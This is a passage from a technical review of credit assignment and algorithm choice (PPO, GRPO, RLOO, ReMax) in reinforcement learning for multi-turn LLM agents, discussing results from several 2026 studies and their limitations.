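Turn-level credit scores 23 points higher than token-level credit when the critic learns only the values that the model uses, but token-level credit scores nearly 8 points higher when the critic learns both token and turn values. Training the critic on turn values as well raised the score of token-level credit by 22.6 points, although the rule for assigning credit stayed the same. A poor result for token-level credit may therefore be due to a poor critic, as the experiments with VinePPO and TPPO also suggest. Chen and colleagues evaluated each trained model with three sampling seeds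 but did not repeat the training, so chance may account for part of these differences.

They also found that keeping only the first two of the model's 28 layers in the critic cut the time spent on it by 87 per cent on ALFWorld and 91 per cent on WebShop, and success rates went up. If this holds elsewhere, PPO needs less compute than the figures for full-sized critics in the terminal tasks suggest.

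### Mixing episode and step credit without a critic

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the two signals in GiGPO. The episode advantage is coarse, while the step advantage compares only a few episodes that happened to pass through the same observation, possibly with different histories. The method, GACA, chooses a mixture for each step by how surprising the response was:

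weight on the step advantage = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

where c is the response's average negative log-probability per token, divided by the average over the episode. A typical response gets a weight of 0.75, and one that is twice as surprising relies on the step advantage alone. The reasoning is that an uncertain model is more likely to be at a point where different actions lead to different results. As with entropy, this can fail if the model is merely unsure how to phrase something.

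The study's own controls used the same advantages and the same training set-up for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Weight on the step advantage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0, episode only | 85.9 |
| 1, step only | 84.6 |
| 0.5 at every step | 93.1 |
| 0.75 at every step | 92.4 |
| Adaptive weights in random order | 88.5 |
| Adaptive weights | 96.9 |

A fixed mixture accounted for about 7 of the 11 points gained over episode-only credit. Shuffling the adaptive weights within each episode lowered the score by 8.3 points, which is good evidence that their placement matters. However, each figure is the best of many evaluations on 128 tasks during training, and the main method was trained once per setting. The 3.8-point difference between adaptive and fixed weights corresponds to about five tasks.

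### Credit for actions that pay off much later

Agents sometimes need to take actions that help only many turns later. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks too long for the model's context. The program periodically clears the context, and the agent keeps only what it has saved in files. They used PPO with one advantage per response and clipped each token's ratio separately. They argue that estimates for whole responses are stable, while dividing a reward among tokens depends on a learned value function and adds noise.

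That argument is weaker in their own set-up, where λ and γ are both 1. Token-level GAE would then subtract the critic's prediction at each token from the same final reward, rather than use those predictions to divide the reward among tokens. This can add noise only if the critic is less accurate within a response than at its start.

Luo and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 54.4 per cent of test tasks, against 48.0 for the best other trained agent. Those agents differed in how they handled memory, so the lead is weak evidence about the unit of credit. A more informative control left the rewards and the critic unchanged but removed every response that touched the memory files from the policy's loss. Success fell to 21.1 per cent, close to the untrained model's 17.4. The agent gets no immediate reward for saving a note, so it learned to do so from rewards that arrived many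 turns later. A low λ or a strong discount over tokens would have removed most of that signal unless the critic had already learned the value of a good note.

### Baselines that share a name

Scores labelled "PPO" or "GRPO" in different agent papers often come from different algorithms. For ALFWorld and WebShop, Chen and colleagues take their GRPO, RLOO, GiGPO and ordinary PPO results from the original GiGPO paper. That paper's PPO copies the episode's reward to the end of every response and runs GAE within each response separately, so its critic passes no credit between turns, unlike Chen and colleagues' own token-level PPO.

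Quoted baselines can also be much too low. The GACA study quotes 72.8 per cent for GRPO on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same figure as in the VETTA comparison. But the GACA study's own episode-only control, which uses essentially the same advantage as GRPO, reached 85.9 per cent. The 13-point difference therefore comes from longer training, choosing the best checkpoint and other details, but anyone who compared GACA only with the quoted figure would wrongly attribute it to finer credit.

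The agent studies also tend to use a single small batch size. CAPO and GACA use 128 episodes per update, and Luo and colleagues use 64. In the terminal tasks, PPO led at a batch size of 128 but no longer led at 2,048. Turn-level methods may well lose their lead at larger batch sizes too, but none of these papers tested this.

In CAPO's results at a batch size of 128, PPO and GRPO were nearly level on HotpotQA and GRPO was 5 points ahead on ALFWorld, so PPO did not show its expected lead. The terminal study trained its critic beforehand and gave it access to the answers, so its results may be closer to the best PPO can do than to what a developer would get with standard settings.

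### Choosing among the four algorithms

PPO is the only one of the four methods that works if the environment can't be reset. But it needs a critic, so only the other three work if a critic of any useful size won't fit in memory.

When either kind of algorithm can be used, the choice depends on how large the batch can be relative to the noise, which varies with the length and difficulty of the task. GRPO caught up with sensibly tuned PPO at batches of 256 to 1,024 responses in mathematics and about 2,000 episodes in the terminal tasks. These thresholds come from models of three and four billion parameters, so only their rough size is likely to carry over to other models. The mathematics runs stopped at 4,096 tokens, so the thresholds also don't cover the single responses of 20,000 tokens or more that reasoning models now write.

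Doubling the batch size in a short trial can show which side of the threshold a task is on. While noise dominates, doubling improves the expected cosine by a factor of up to 1.4, so each update should make visibly more progress. If the updates don't improve, the batch was already large enough that a critic has little noise left to remove.

The type of reward matters mainly for the choice between GRPO and RLOO. GRPO divides each update by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1 and groups have at most 16 responses, that standard deviation is at least 0.24 in any group containing both rewards, so the division can't enlarge an update by much more than a factor of four. Graded scores can have a much smaller standard deviation, with no fixed minimum. In Pendulum with 25 actions, the spread of rewards in some groups was 657 times that in others by the end of training,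 and GRPO did worse with the division than without it. RLOO is therefore safer for scores from a reward model, which are graded.

RLOO also looks better than ReMax when each method generates two responses per prompt. Let σ² be the variance of the rewards for a prompt, μ their average and b the reward of the greedy response. If rewards and gradient sizes are unrelated, ReMax's noise is proportional to σ² + (b − μ)², while RLOO's, averaged over its two responses, is proportional to σ². ReMax is therefore at least as noisy as RLOO, but it runs the computationally demanding backward pass on only one of the two responses.

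| Situation | First algorithm to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short responses, scores from a reward model | RLOO | Direct tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, on models from 2023 |
| Up to 4,000 tokens, checked answers, 1,000 or more responses per update | GRPO or RLOO | GRPO tested directly; RLOO only on control tasks |
| The same, with up to a few hundred responses | PPO with α = 0.5 | Three runs per setting, one model |
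| Agents with many turns, up to about 500 episodes per update | PPO with a trained critic and λ close to 1 | One run per setting; CAPO's results for ordinary PPO are less favourable |
| Agents with many turns, about 2,000 episodes | GRPO, to save compute | One run per setting |
| An environment that can't be reset | PPO | Follows from how the methods work |
| Too little memory to train on two responses per prompt | ReMax | No test in any of these studies |

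Among these studies, only the CAPO comparison ran a new test of RLOO on agents. RLOO scored close to GRPO on question answering and shopping but trailed it by 2 to 6 points on ALFWorld. None of the studies varied RLOO's batch size with a language model. ReMax is missing from all of them, although *SPPO* used it as a baseline for mathematical reasoning. ReMax's place in the table is therefore based on the noise formula and on how little it has to store.

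For agents, the unit of credit can be chosen after λ, the discount and the critic are well tuned. Removing the discount brought token-level credit to within about a point of turn-level credit on WebShop, and training the critic on turn values raised the success rate by more than 20 points.
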